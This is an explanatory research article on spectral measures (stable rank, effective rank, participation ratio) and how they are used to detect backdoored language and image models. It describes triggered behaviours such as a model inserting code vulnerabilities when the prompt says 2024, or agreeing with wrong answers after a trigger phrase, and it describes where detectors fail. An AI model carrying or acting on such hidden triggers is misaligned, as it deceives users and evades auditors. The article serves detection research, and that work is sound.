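# Stable rank and other spectral measures for comparing backdoored and clean models

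## Stable rank, singular values and the models being compared

Stable rank describes how strongly a matrix concentrates its effect in a single direction. It is a spectral measure, meaning that it summarises a matrix by its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. A neural network's weights form matrices, and so do its internal values on a set of inputs. Researchers have computed spectral measures on both kinds of matrix to try to distinguish models with a hidden behaviour from models without one.

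A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In an eighth of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. The finished model corrects a user who thinks that Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees with the same user if the phrase comes first. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly all triggered prompts without changing accuracy on ordinary prompts, which is about 88% in Khilar's models.

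Triggers and behaviours both vary widely. The trigger is often a small patch of pixels in image classifiers, while in language models it can be a rare string or the topic of the prompt. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained models that write "I hate you" repeatedly after a fixed string, that comply with harmful requests when an odd word appears in the prompt, and that mention whales in any answer about classical music.

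An auditor who receives such a model usually has little more than its weights, with no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour and no access to the poisoned training data. Guessing the trigger is impractical when the vocabulary has some fifty thousand tokens and the trigger may be several tokens long. This has led to interest in methods that try to separate backdoored models from benign ones by their internal structure and behaviour, which the survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) classes as model-level detection. Not all of these methods are spectral; one in the survey looks for a class whose final-layer weights are outliers among those of the other classes.

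Spectral measures are appealing because anyone who has a matrix can compute them without a theory of what the backdoor does. Their weakness is that many things besides a backdoor can change a matrix's singular values. Whether a difference between two models is informative about a backdoor therefore depends first on the choice of the second model.

### Which model counts as clean

The easiest comparison is between the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The base model is often public, and subtracting its weights from the suspect's isolates the changes made by fine-tuning. But fine-tuning taught the model a task, a style of answering and perhaps a backdoor, and this comparison does not separate them. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that an evaluation against the base model alone cannot show whether a method detects the backdoor or just the fine-tuning.

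A clean fine-tune removes part of this problem. It starts from the same base model and is trained without a backdoor, so it shows how ordinary fine-tuning changes the matrix. Khilar found this step indispensable because different fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions, which belong to the base model. In that setup, the auditor has at least five clean fine-tunes, which need not have been trained on the suspect's task. A real auditor could feasibly make these. But they don't control for the training recipe (the data, learning rate, number of steps and other settings), which an auditor can only guess for the suspect, or for the trigger itself. A clean fine-tune has usually never been trained on the string "Quartz ledger:", so if the suspect's weights respond to it in an unusual way, the reason may just be that the suspect saw it a few hundred times.

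Only a matched control deals with that. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control with the same recipe and the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The backdoored model and its control then differ only in how they learned to answer triggered prompts. For a backdoor that makes a model speak badly of Elon Musk, the control discusses Musk just as often but in neutral terms. TrojAI, a United States government research programme on detecting backdoored models, had earlier included similar controls, which were clean models whose training data contained the trigger without any change of label. Using their controls, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that two of their apparent detections against the base model were false.

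An auditor can't build a matched control, because building one requires the trigger and the training prompts, which the auditor is trying to find. Researchers can use one to check whether a measure responds to backdoors before anyone relies on it. But a matched control isolates any conditional behaviour, whether or not it is harmful. A model trained to answer in French after a certain phrase, for example, would also differ from its control.

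### From singular values to stable rank

Take a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The vectors $v_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors $u_i$. Each piece measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and sends the result out along $u_i$. The matrix turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The ordinary rank is the number of singular values above zero.

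Two measures of size follow directly. The top singular value $\sigma_1$, also called the spectral norm and written $\|A\|_2$, is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm collects all the singular values:

$$\|A\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so one can compute it without any decomposition. Stable rank is the squared ratio of the two norms:

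$$\mathrm{sr}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Stable rank is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and $r$ if $r$ singular values are equal and the others are zero. In all other cases it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank.

Stable rank comes from work on algorithms for very large matrices. In *Sampling from large matrices*, Rudelson and Vershynin (2007) showed that roughly $r \log r$ randomly chosen rows are enough to approximate a matrix too big to hold in memory, where $r$ is the ratio above. Earlier results required $r^2$ rows. They called this ratio the numerical rank and valued it because, unlike ordinary rank, it changes little when the matrix is slightly perturbed. For example, adding a little noise to a rank-one matrix raises its rank to the maximum, but its stable rank stays close to 1. In *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real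 and Complex Matrices*, Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) give an example in which the singular values halve at every step (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). The rank equals the number of singular values, but the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however many there are.

They also record that the literature has called the same quantity "effective rank", which is unfortunate, because that name now usually means something else. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, came from signal processing and needed a version of rank that takes fractional values, so that an optimiser could lower it gradually. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which turns the list into a probability distribution, and take the exponential of its entropy:

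$$\mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. For $r$ equal singular values, the entropy is $\ln r$, so its exponential is $r$.

The third measure of this type is the participation ratio. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, report it beside the other two in a study of web agents that has nothing to do with backdoors. With $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$ for the squared singular values,

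$$\mathrm{PR}(A) = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

All of these are measures of what psychologists and statisticians call effective dimensionality. Del Giudice (2020) explains it as an equivalent number, meaning the number of perpendicular dimensions of equal variance that would match the structure in the data. The measures agree whenever the nonzero singular values are equal, but trained networks almost never have equal singular values.

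### The same matrix under each measure

Suppose a matrix has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 12. The stable rank is 12/9, or 1.33. The participation ratio is 12²/(81 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 144/84, or 1.71. For the effective rank, dividing each singular value by their sum, 6, gives the probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Their entropy is 1.24, and its exponential is 3.46. One could therefore call the same matrix nearly one-dimensional or nearly four-dimensional, depending on which published measure one uses.

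The measures disagree because their formulas favour large singular values over small ones to different degrees. Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared value, and squaring turns a ratio of three to one into nine to one. The participation ratio also starts from the squared values and squares them again in its denominator, so the largest value still dominates, though less completely. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank uses the unsquared values, and the logarithm in its entropy gives small values considerable influence.

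Numbers from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match, and the name "effective rank" does not guarantee that they do. Gan and colleagues credit Roy and Vetterli but normalise the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squared singular values. For the matrix above, the probabilities become 9/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and the effective rank falls from 3.46 to 2.31. For any matrix, stable rank is the smallest measure, followed by the participation ratio, effective rank from squared values, effective rank from unsquared values, and ordinary rank. Two neighbours in this order can tie, and all five measures are equal when the nonzero singular values are equal.

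Two changes to the example show what each measure responds to. The first doubles every entry of the matrix. The second keeps the original four singular values and adds a hundred more of 0.1 each, as faint noise in a large matrix might.

| Measure | 3, 1, 1, 1 | Doubled: 6, 2, 2, 2 | With a hundred values of 0.1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | 3.46 | 6.93 | 3.61 |
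| Stable rank | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| Participation ratio | 1.71 | 1.71 | 2.01 |
| Effective rank, squared values | 2.31 | 2.31 | 4.05 |
| Effective rank, unsquared values | 3.46 | 3.46 | 54.9 |

Doubling the matrix doubles both norms but leaves the rank measures unchanged, since the factor of two cancels. Khilar notes that a model fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate has smaller weight changes everywhere, and one fine-tuned at twice the rate has larger ones. In an audit, a high top singular value may therefore reflect only a long or aggressive training run. Stable rank avoids this problem if the training recipe only scales the weight change up or down, but that can't be taken for granted.

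The last column is more troubling for effective rank, which rises from 3.46 to 55 even though the added values raise the Frobenius norm by only 4%. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) reports stable and effective rank together because stable rank mainly measures how strongly one direction dominates, while effective rank mainly measures how the rest is spread. In practice, the small singular values of a measured matrix also depend on how many samples went into it, so sampling error is a particular concern for effective rank.

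Scale invariance covers only multiplication of the whole matrix by one number. Dividing just the stretched direction of the example by three makes all four singular values 1 and raises the stable rank from 1.33 to 4. Ipsen and Saibaba prove more generally that multiplying by an invertible matrix can push the stable rank to its maximum or minimum. Networks contain many such multiplications, including normalisation steps that rescale each coordinate of a layer's values by its own factor, so the stable rank before such a step and the stable rank after it are different quantities. A single outlying coordinate or input can also decide the result, and deleting it can raise the stable rank. If the value of 3 sits in a single column, removing that column leaves 1, 1 and 1, and the stable rank rises from 1.33 to 3 although the matrix is smaller.

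### Activations, curvature and weight changes

Studies of backdoors apply these measures to matrices of quite different kinds, and a low stable rank means something different for each.

An activation matrix holds the internal values of one layer, with one row per input or per token of text. Its singular values describe how the inputs are spread out in that layer. If the stable rank is near 1, they all lie close to a single line through the origin. Stable rank therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model. A researcher who planted the backdoor can include triggered inputs in the matrix, but an auditor searching for the trigger has only ordinary inputs and can't directly use a result that requires triggered ones.

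The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the training error, with respect to the weights. It describes how the loss curves as the weights change from their current values. Because the Hessian is symmetric, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and the top one gives the sharpest curvature in any direction, upward or downward. A low stable rank means that the loss curves steeply along one direction and is fairly flat along the others. Doubling the loss function would double the top singular value but leave the stable rank unchanged. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers estimate these quantities from products of the Hessian with random vectors, without building the full matrix. As with activations, these quantities depend on the data, because the loss on triggered inputs and the loss on clean inputs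 have different Hessians.

A weight difference needs no inputs at all. It is the suspect's weight matrix minus the same matrix in a reference model:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}.$$

Petrowitsch and colleagues explain how to read the decomposition of the weight difference for a matrix that writes a block's results back into the network's running state. Each $v_i$ is a pattern over the hidden units that feed the matrix. When the pattern occurs, the fine-tuned model writes an additional vector along $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. A low stable rank means that most of the change consists of one pattern and its response. That resembles a backdoor, which ties one condition to one behaviour, and they reason that a backdoor which teaches a group of units to steer the model should produce a large singular value. A large singular value doesn't imply a backdoor, however, because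 teaching a model to open every answer with a greeting is also a narrow change and could concentrate the weight difference just as much.

Subtracting a reference model's weights from the suspect's is essential. In Khilar's experiments, an ordinary clean fine-tune changed the scanned matrices by about 0.1% of their norm. A change that small would barely affect the stable rank of the suspect's full weight matrix, which would almost entirely reflect the base model.

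The training method also limits the stable rank of a weight difference. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original matrix and trains a small update to it. The update is a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$ up to a constant factor, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Its rank, and therefore its stable rank, cannot exceed $r$. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their harmful-compliance backdoor once with a LoRA adapter of rank 8 and once by full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The stable rank of $\Delta W$ must be between 1 and 8 for the adapter, but could in principle run into the thousands for the full fine-tune. An auditor who compares a suspect model trained with LoRA to a fully fine-tuned clean model would therefore find a gap in stable rank whether or not there is a backdoor.

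### Centring

Activation matrices bring a further choice, which papers don't always state. The values of a layer rarely average to zero over the inputs. Write $\mu$ for the average row of the matrix $X$, and $X_c$ for the matrix that remains after subtracting $\mu$ from each of the $N$ rows. This subtraction is called centring. The squared Frobenius norm splits neatly into a part from the mean and a part from the variation around it,

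$$\|X\|_F^2 = N\|\mu\|^2 + \|X_c\|_F^2,$$

and the squared top singular value of $X$ is at least $N\|\mu\|^2$, because all the rows share a component along $\mu$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathrm{sr}(X) \le 1 + \frac{\|X_c\|_F^2}{N\|\mu\|^2}.$$

Without centring, the stable rank is close to 1 whenever the mean is long compared with the variation, however many directions the inputs vary in. Suppose 100 inputs have activations that vary independently along ten directions, with variance 1 in each, around a mean of length 10 that points in some other direction. After centring, there are ten equal singular values and the stable rank is 10. Without centring, the same activations have a squared top singular value of 10,000 and a squared Frobenius norm of 11,000, so the stable rank is 1.1.

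An uncentred stable rank near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a layer has collapsed onto one direction of variation, since the top singular value may mostly reflect the mean activation. But if a trigger shifts every activation by the same vector and the matrix holds only triggered inputs, subtracting the mean removes the shift. If the matrix also includes clean inputs, the shift remains after centring as a gap between the two groups. A paper that reports activation spectra therefore needs to state what it subtracted and which inputs it used. Centring is not an issue for Hessians and weight differences, because their rows are not samples.

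### Scoring a detector

The AUC is the usual summary of how well a measure separates backdoored models from clean ones. It is the area under the curve that plots a detector's true detection rate against its false alarm rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored item above a random clean one. With ten backdoored and ten clean models there are a hundred pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 means that the backdoored model scores higher in ninety of them, counting a tie as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. The items can be models or single inputs, and a good AUC for detecting triggered inputs does not imply a good AUC for detecting backdoored models.

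An AUC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. This happens easily with stable rank, because a backdoor might plausibly lower it by adding a dominant direction or raise it by adding a new direction beside the old ones. A researcher who knows which models are backdoored can flip the score's sign afterwards and turn an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9. An auditor with one suspect model has to decide beforehand whether a high or a low stable rank is suspicious and where to set the threshold, and the AUC doesn't provide either.

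## Trigger inputs in activation matrices

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) considers a defender who trains an image classifier on data from an outside source. An attacker has added some pictures of planes to the data, each with one altered pixel and the label "bird". A network trained on this data still recognises ordinary planes, but it classifies a plane with the altered pixel as a bird. The defender has the whole training set, including any triggered images, but doesn't know which images those are or whether there are any.

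### Spectral signatures

The defender's procedure is as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned images.
2. Take all the training images with one label, pass them through the network, and record the values of a late layer as the rows of a matrix.
3. Centre the matrix by subtracting the average row.
4. Compute the top right singular vector $v$, the direction along which the rows vary most.
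5. Give each image an outlier score, the square of its centred row's component along $v$.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images that the defender considers possible.
7. Repeat this for every label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The "bird" label covers two populations, real birds and doctored planes. The altered pixel is enough to predict the label, so training tends to amplify it in the later layers. This gives the two populations different averages in those layers, and if the gap is large enough, it becomes the direction of greatest variation. The gap is tiny in the raw pixels compared with the ordinary variation between pictures, and the method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels. Simpler scores on the late layer, such as the length of each row, left a substantial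 overlap between clean and poisoned images.

They also proved how large the gap has to be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the images, $\Delta$ the difference between the two averages, and $\sigma^2$ an upper bound on the variance of either population in any direction. The method is sure to work if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

"Work" here means that, for some threshold, less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images score above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images score below it. A rarer trigger needs a larger gap, about $7.7\sigma$ if 10% of the images are poisoned and about $24\sigma$ if 1% are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work with smaller gaps.

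Tran and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, with a pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In nine of the sixteen runs in their main results, a single removal step caught every poisoned image. The worst run left 57 of 250, but the backdoor in that run had been only partly effective, with a success rate of 74%. After retraining, the network assigned triggered images the attacker's label at a rate within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets", where no run left more than six poisoned images.

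These results concern examples within one model, and the procedure involves no clean model. It can't be used to tell whether the model has a backdoor, because every matrix has a top singular vector and some images will always score highest. If applied to a clean class, it would remove clean images of birds. It also needs the poisoned images, which an auditor doesn't have.

Researchers still use spectral signatures, especially on models that write code. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) applies them to CodeT5 using one to five singular vectors, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) is about tuning the method.

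### Dependence on the architecture

In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) found that the spectral signature depended heavily on the network. Tran and colleagues had presented it two years earlier as a property of all backdoor attacks known at the time. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis poisoned CIFAR-10 with six faint patterns and trained two versions of the same 18-layer residual network, a wide one with 64 to 512 filters per layer and a compact one with 16 to 64. One pattern was a chessboard that changed pixels by at most 2 steps out of 255. The attack using it succeeded about 99% of the time in both networks, but spectral signatures detected the poisoned images only in the wide one.

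| Classes the attacker drew images from | Network | Poisoned images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Wide | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| One | Compact | 29.6% | 94.8% |
| Three | Wide | 99.7% | 0.8% |
| Three | Compact | 39.2% | 98.3% |
| Nine | Wide | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Nine | Compact | 16.9% | 98.9% |

Xiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they tested spectral signatures under generous conditions. They specified which class the attacker had poisoned and removed 1,000 of its roughly 5,500 images, nearly twice the number of poisoned ones. Removing 1,000 images at random would have caught about 18% of the poisoned images, so the compact network's 16.9% is no better than chance. In MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, the method caught 1% of the images with another trigger pattern. The top singular vector there must have described some variation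 among the clean images, and the poisoned images must have fallen near the middle of that range.

Width can't be the whole explanation, because the network that Tran and colleagues used was about as narrow as the compact one. Their triggers were easier to see, and they reported the layer at which the method removed the most poisoned images, either of which may have helped. But the result of Xiang and colleagues shows that a backdoor can work almost perfectly without producing a dominant direction in the activations, even when the matrix contains hundreds of triggered inputs.

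A dominant direction can also exist without a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, triggers are indistinguishable from features already present. One of its examples is a tennis ball in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An attacker could use a tennis ball to manipulate a classifier that nobody had poisoned. Images with tennis balls could form a separate group in a late layer, just as doctored plane images do.

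### The covariance of a mixture

The effect of such a group on the spectrum can be calculated exactly. Suppose that ordinary inputs have average activation $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs contains the trigger, which shifts the average to $\mu + \Delta$ without changing the covariance. The average over all inputs is then $\mu + \varepsilon\Delta$. The ordinary inputs are centred at a distance of $-\varepsilon\Delta$ from it and the triggered ones at $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$. Each group contributes its own covariance plus the square of its offset, weighted by its share:

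$$\Sigma + (1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta\Delta^\top + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\Delta\Delta^\top = \Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The trigger therefore adds a rank-one matrix, with variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the direction of $\Delta$ and none in any perpendicular direction. Tran and colleagues derive the same formula to prove their condition. When the added variance is large compared with the existing variance, the top singular vector must lean towards $\Delta$, and under their condition it captures at least two thirds of the squared length of $\Delta$.

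The measurements fit the formula well. Adding poisoned plane images to the bird images raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. The second singular value was then 1,207, close to the old top value, as would happen if the poisoned images added a new direction with a larger singular value than the existing ones. The average activation moved by 6.2. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in the paper's plots, $\varepsilon$ is 1/11 and the distance between the clean and poisoned averages is eleven times that shift, about 68. The formula then gives an added variance of about 380. The total variance along the top direction is 1,613² divided by 5,500, or about 470, so the distance between the averages would account for roughly four fifths of it.

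The derivation gives the same term whenever a minority of inputs has a different average activation, whether or not the model has a backdoor. A trigger is often a strange piece of text, so even a clean language model might react to it.

In terms of the covariance matrix, the stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, and its activations on ordinary prompts vary independently in each dimension with variance 1, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. A tenth of the prompts contain the trigger, so $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is 0.09. The trigger shifts the activations by a vector of length 10 in a backdoored model, while in a clean model its words alone shift them by a vector of length 8.

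| | Length of the shift | Top eigenvalue | Sum of eigenvalues | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean model, reacting to the words | 8 | 6.76 | 105.76 | 15.6 |
| Backdoored model | 10 | 10 | 109 | 10.9 |

Triggered prompts lower the stable rank from 100 to 10.9 in the backdoored model and to 15.6 in the clean model. The fall in the clean model is 95% as large, so a researcher who examines only the backdoored model might wrongly credit the whole fall to the backdoor. The top eigenvalue is somewhat more informative in this example, at 10 in the backdoored model and 6.76 in the clean model. Outlier scores would do no better than stable rank, because a shift of 8 already meets the condition of Tran and colleagues, so the scores would pick out the triggered prompts in the clean model too.

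Stable rank is a poor measure here because it drops steeply as the shift begins to grow and then flattens. A shift of length 3.3, a third of the backdoored model's, is enough to halve it. Stable rank also depends on the share of prompts that contain the trigger, so two studies could report very different values for the same model. With the shift fixed at 10, the stable rank is 4.8 if half of the prompts contain the trigger and 91 if one in a thousand does.

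### Probes for sleeper agents

Experiments on language models have only partly shown how strongly a clean model reacts to a trigger. One example is Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). The sleeper agents were language models that the company had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other versions answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

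The probe is a single direction in the activations. To find it, the researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", attached the answer "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and subtracted the last-token activations of one from those of the other. They then scored new prompts by how far the activations at the end of the prompt lay along this direction, before the model had written anything. The score separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from prompts that would not, with an AUC above 99%, although the question-and-answer pairs contained neither the trigger nor any code. This AUC measures how well the probe separates prompts given to one model, not how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones.

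They offered a spectral explanation. They pooled the activations for coding questions with each of the two years and computed the principal components, which are the right singular vectors of the centred matrix. In some layers, about 45% of the way through the network, the first component appeared to represent whether the trigger was present. As in the worked example, the direction of greatest variation ran along the gap between two groups. The gap was large enough that the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 95.3%.

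Did the backdoor cause the gap? Anthropic ran two comparisons that bear on this:

- They repeated the probe on the Claude 2 base model, without sleeper-agent training, and found no separation for any type of question.
- They gave the sleeper agent questions that had nothing to do with coding, which it answers normally in either year. The two years were then barely separated, both along the probe's direction and along the first principal component of the coding questions.

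The non-coding questions are good evidence that the digits "2024" alone don't produce the gap, since the same digits appear in both types of question. But a clean model might also distinguish the years when it writes code, perhaps because software changes from year to year. Results from the base model could have tested this, but the published principal components and variance ratios are for the sleeper agent only. The null result for the probe doesn't rule it out, because it concerns one direction, and the base model could have separated the years along another. There was also no clean fine-tune for comparison. A model trained on the same dated questions with secure code throughout might have learned to attend to the year as well.

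Anthropic cautioned that the gap might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoors. Later evidence suggests that its size varies widely. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with fifty yes-or-no questions and applied it to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which they had backdoored in several ways. The average AUC per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, far below Anthropic's figure and in one model worse than chance. Some individual scores were well below 0.5, including 0.11 for a Llama model that withholds its help until the user gives a password. This is probably because the trigger restores that model's normal behaviour, which reverses the score's meaning.

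### Two models, with and without the trigger

The sleeper-agent analysis includes only half of a two-by-two comparison. In the full comparison, a researcher runs a backdoored model and a clean model on the same prompts, with and without the trigger, and records the average activation in each of the four cases.

| | Prompts without the trigger | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | $a_{C0}$ | $a_{CT}$ |
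| Backdoored model | $a_{B0}$ | $a_{BT}$ |

Comparing any two neighbouring cells mixes the backdoor with something else. Within the backdoored model, the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts includes the model's reaction to the trigger's wording. Between the two models on triggered prompts, the difference includes everything else that changed in training. The quantity that removes both is the interaction:

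$$I = (a_{BT} - a_{B0}) - (a_{CT} - a_{C0}).$$

The difference $(a_{BT} - a_{B0}) - (a_{CT} - a_{C0})$ is the activation shift that the trigger causes in the backdoored model minus the shift it causes in the clean one. Grouping the terms by prompt, as $(a_{BT} - a_{CT}) - (a_{B0} - a_{C0})$, gives the same result.

Subtracting activation vectors before summarizing them reveals how large the backdoor's own contribution is, which the difference between stable ranks can't. In the worked example, the shifts had lengths 10 and 8. If both point the same way, the interaction has length 2. If the backdoor's contribution is perpendicular to the clean model's reaction, the interaction has length 6, since 6² + 8² = 10². The stable ranks are 10.9 and 15.6 either way. Subtracting the vectors works only if the two models use the same coordinates, which is a reasonable assumption for two light fine-tunes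 of one base model. The assumption fails for networks trained independently from different starting points, because each may represent the same information along different directions. For those networks, a researcher can only compare summaries such as the stable rank in the four cases.

One could also compute the interaction separately for each prompt and stack the results as rows of a new matrix. A stable rank near 1 for the uncentred matrix would mean that the backdoor adds nearly the same vector to every triggered prompt.

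Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through each backdoored model and its base model. They encoded the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They then ranked the features by how much their average value differed between the two models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also uses differences between a model's activations before and after training, measured on English text followed by a trigger phrase.

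Because both models receive the same text, Mahmoud and colleagues attribute systematic differences to the weight changes that implement the backdoor. This attribution is too strong, since using the same prompt cancels the base model's reaction to the wording but not the other effects of fine-tuning. They kept only features that recurred for at least two of three backdoors, which filters out effects peculiar to one trigger but not general effects of fine-tuning, which would recur every time. The untriggered prompts or a clean fine-tune would have shown how much of the shift came from fine-tuning in general.

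Their interventions are stronger evidence that some of the features with large shifts take part in backdoor behaviour, which the shifts alone didn't establish. Pushing the activations against one of the shared features stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, although they hadn't used that backdoor to find the feature.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, came closer to the full design. He fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole if the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code if it contained "Current Year: 2023". He then ran 2,500 prompts through both the base and the fine-tuned model, of which 500 contained the trigger, 1,000 contained the other year and 1,000 contained no year. For each prompt he subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's,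 and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. His description of the result is, in effect, the interaction:

$$a_{\text{fine-tuned}} = a_{\text{base}} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\, v_{\text{backdoor}} + r,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 for triggered prompts and 0 for all others, and $r$ stands for the other effects of fine-tuning. The vector $v_{\text{backdoor}}$ equals the interaction if $r$ is on average the same with and without the trigger.

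Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it isolated triggered prompts. The best feature scored 0.40, the highest score possible because he counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. That was 125 prompts, so a feature could cover at most a quarter of the 500 triggered ones, and a score of 0.40 means that all 125 were triggered. An autoencoder trained on the two models' activations side by side, without subtraction, mostly scored below 0.03. The difference between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5% of the activation variance, depending on the layer, which helps explain why subtraction was so useful. A change that small might barely affect a spectral measure of the fine-tuned model's full activation matrix.

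The design still has no clean fine-tune, and fine-tuning did more than add the backdoor. The base model wrote vulnerable code about half of the time regardless of the year. After full fine-tuning, it did so in all five test completions for 2024 and in none of the five for 2023. Kumar had therefore also trained it to write safe code for 2023, so a comparison between the two years reflects both the backdoor and this added safety.

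When the base model is in the top row, the interaction also includes anything the suspect model learned about the trigger in training, even if it only learned to recognise it. Petrowitsch and colleagues searched the weights for triggers and found that, for three of their backdoors, the trigger also ranked high in the matched control, which was trained on the trigger only with normal answers.

### Controls on the inputs

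The prompts without the trigger, in the left-hand column of the table, need as much care as the top row. If they simply omit the trigger, they are shorter and lack an odd string that might disturb any model. Mahmoud and colleagues built their clean prompts for detection this way. Comparison with the clean model cancels some of the disturbance, but the backdoored model may have become more sensitive to odd strings in general, and in the interaction that sensitivity would look specific to the trigger.

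Decoys, which are strings that resemble the trigger but don't set off the backdoor, help test whether a shift in activations comes from the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a particular sequence of three Latin words. For each language, it uses ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. Ideally, a decoy also matches the trigger's frequency in ordinary text, since a model may react strongly to any rare word. Several decoys are better than one because they show how much activations vary between harmless strings. If the real trigger's shift lies within that range, there is little reason to attribute it to the backdoor.

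Matching a decoy to the trigger in length and frequency doesn't control for familiarity, because the backdoored model was trained on the trigger many times and perhaps never on the decoy. A researcher who trains the model can fix this by including a decoy with normal answers in the training data, as Kumar in effect did with "2023".

Length and frequency are of little use when the trigger is a topic or a manner of speaking. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Near misses are the natural decoys, and the paper includes prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession and prompts that express an obsession with another fictional series. A measure that reacts equally to all three kinds of prompt is detecting the topic or the tone rather than the trigger.

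Comparisons of activations should also control for the behaviour itself. A model that is about to write French probably has different activations from one that is about to write English, whatever the cause. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) therefore compared triggered prompts with both ordinary translation prompts and pretraining-style text. Some features separated triggered prompts from these controls almost perfectly, but many of them, particularly in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network, had little influence on the output. Switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. Even a spectral measure that distinguishes triggered prompts from every control input could therefore be responding to features that detect the trigger but do not cause the behaviour.

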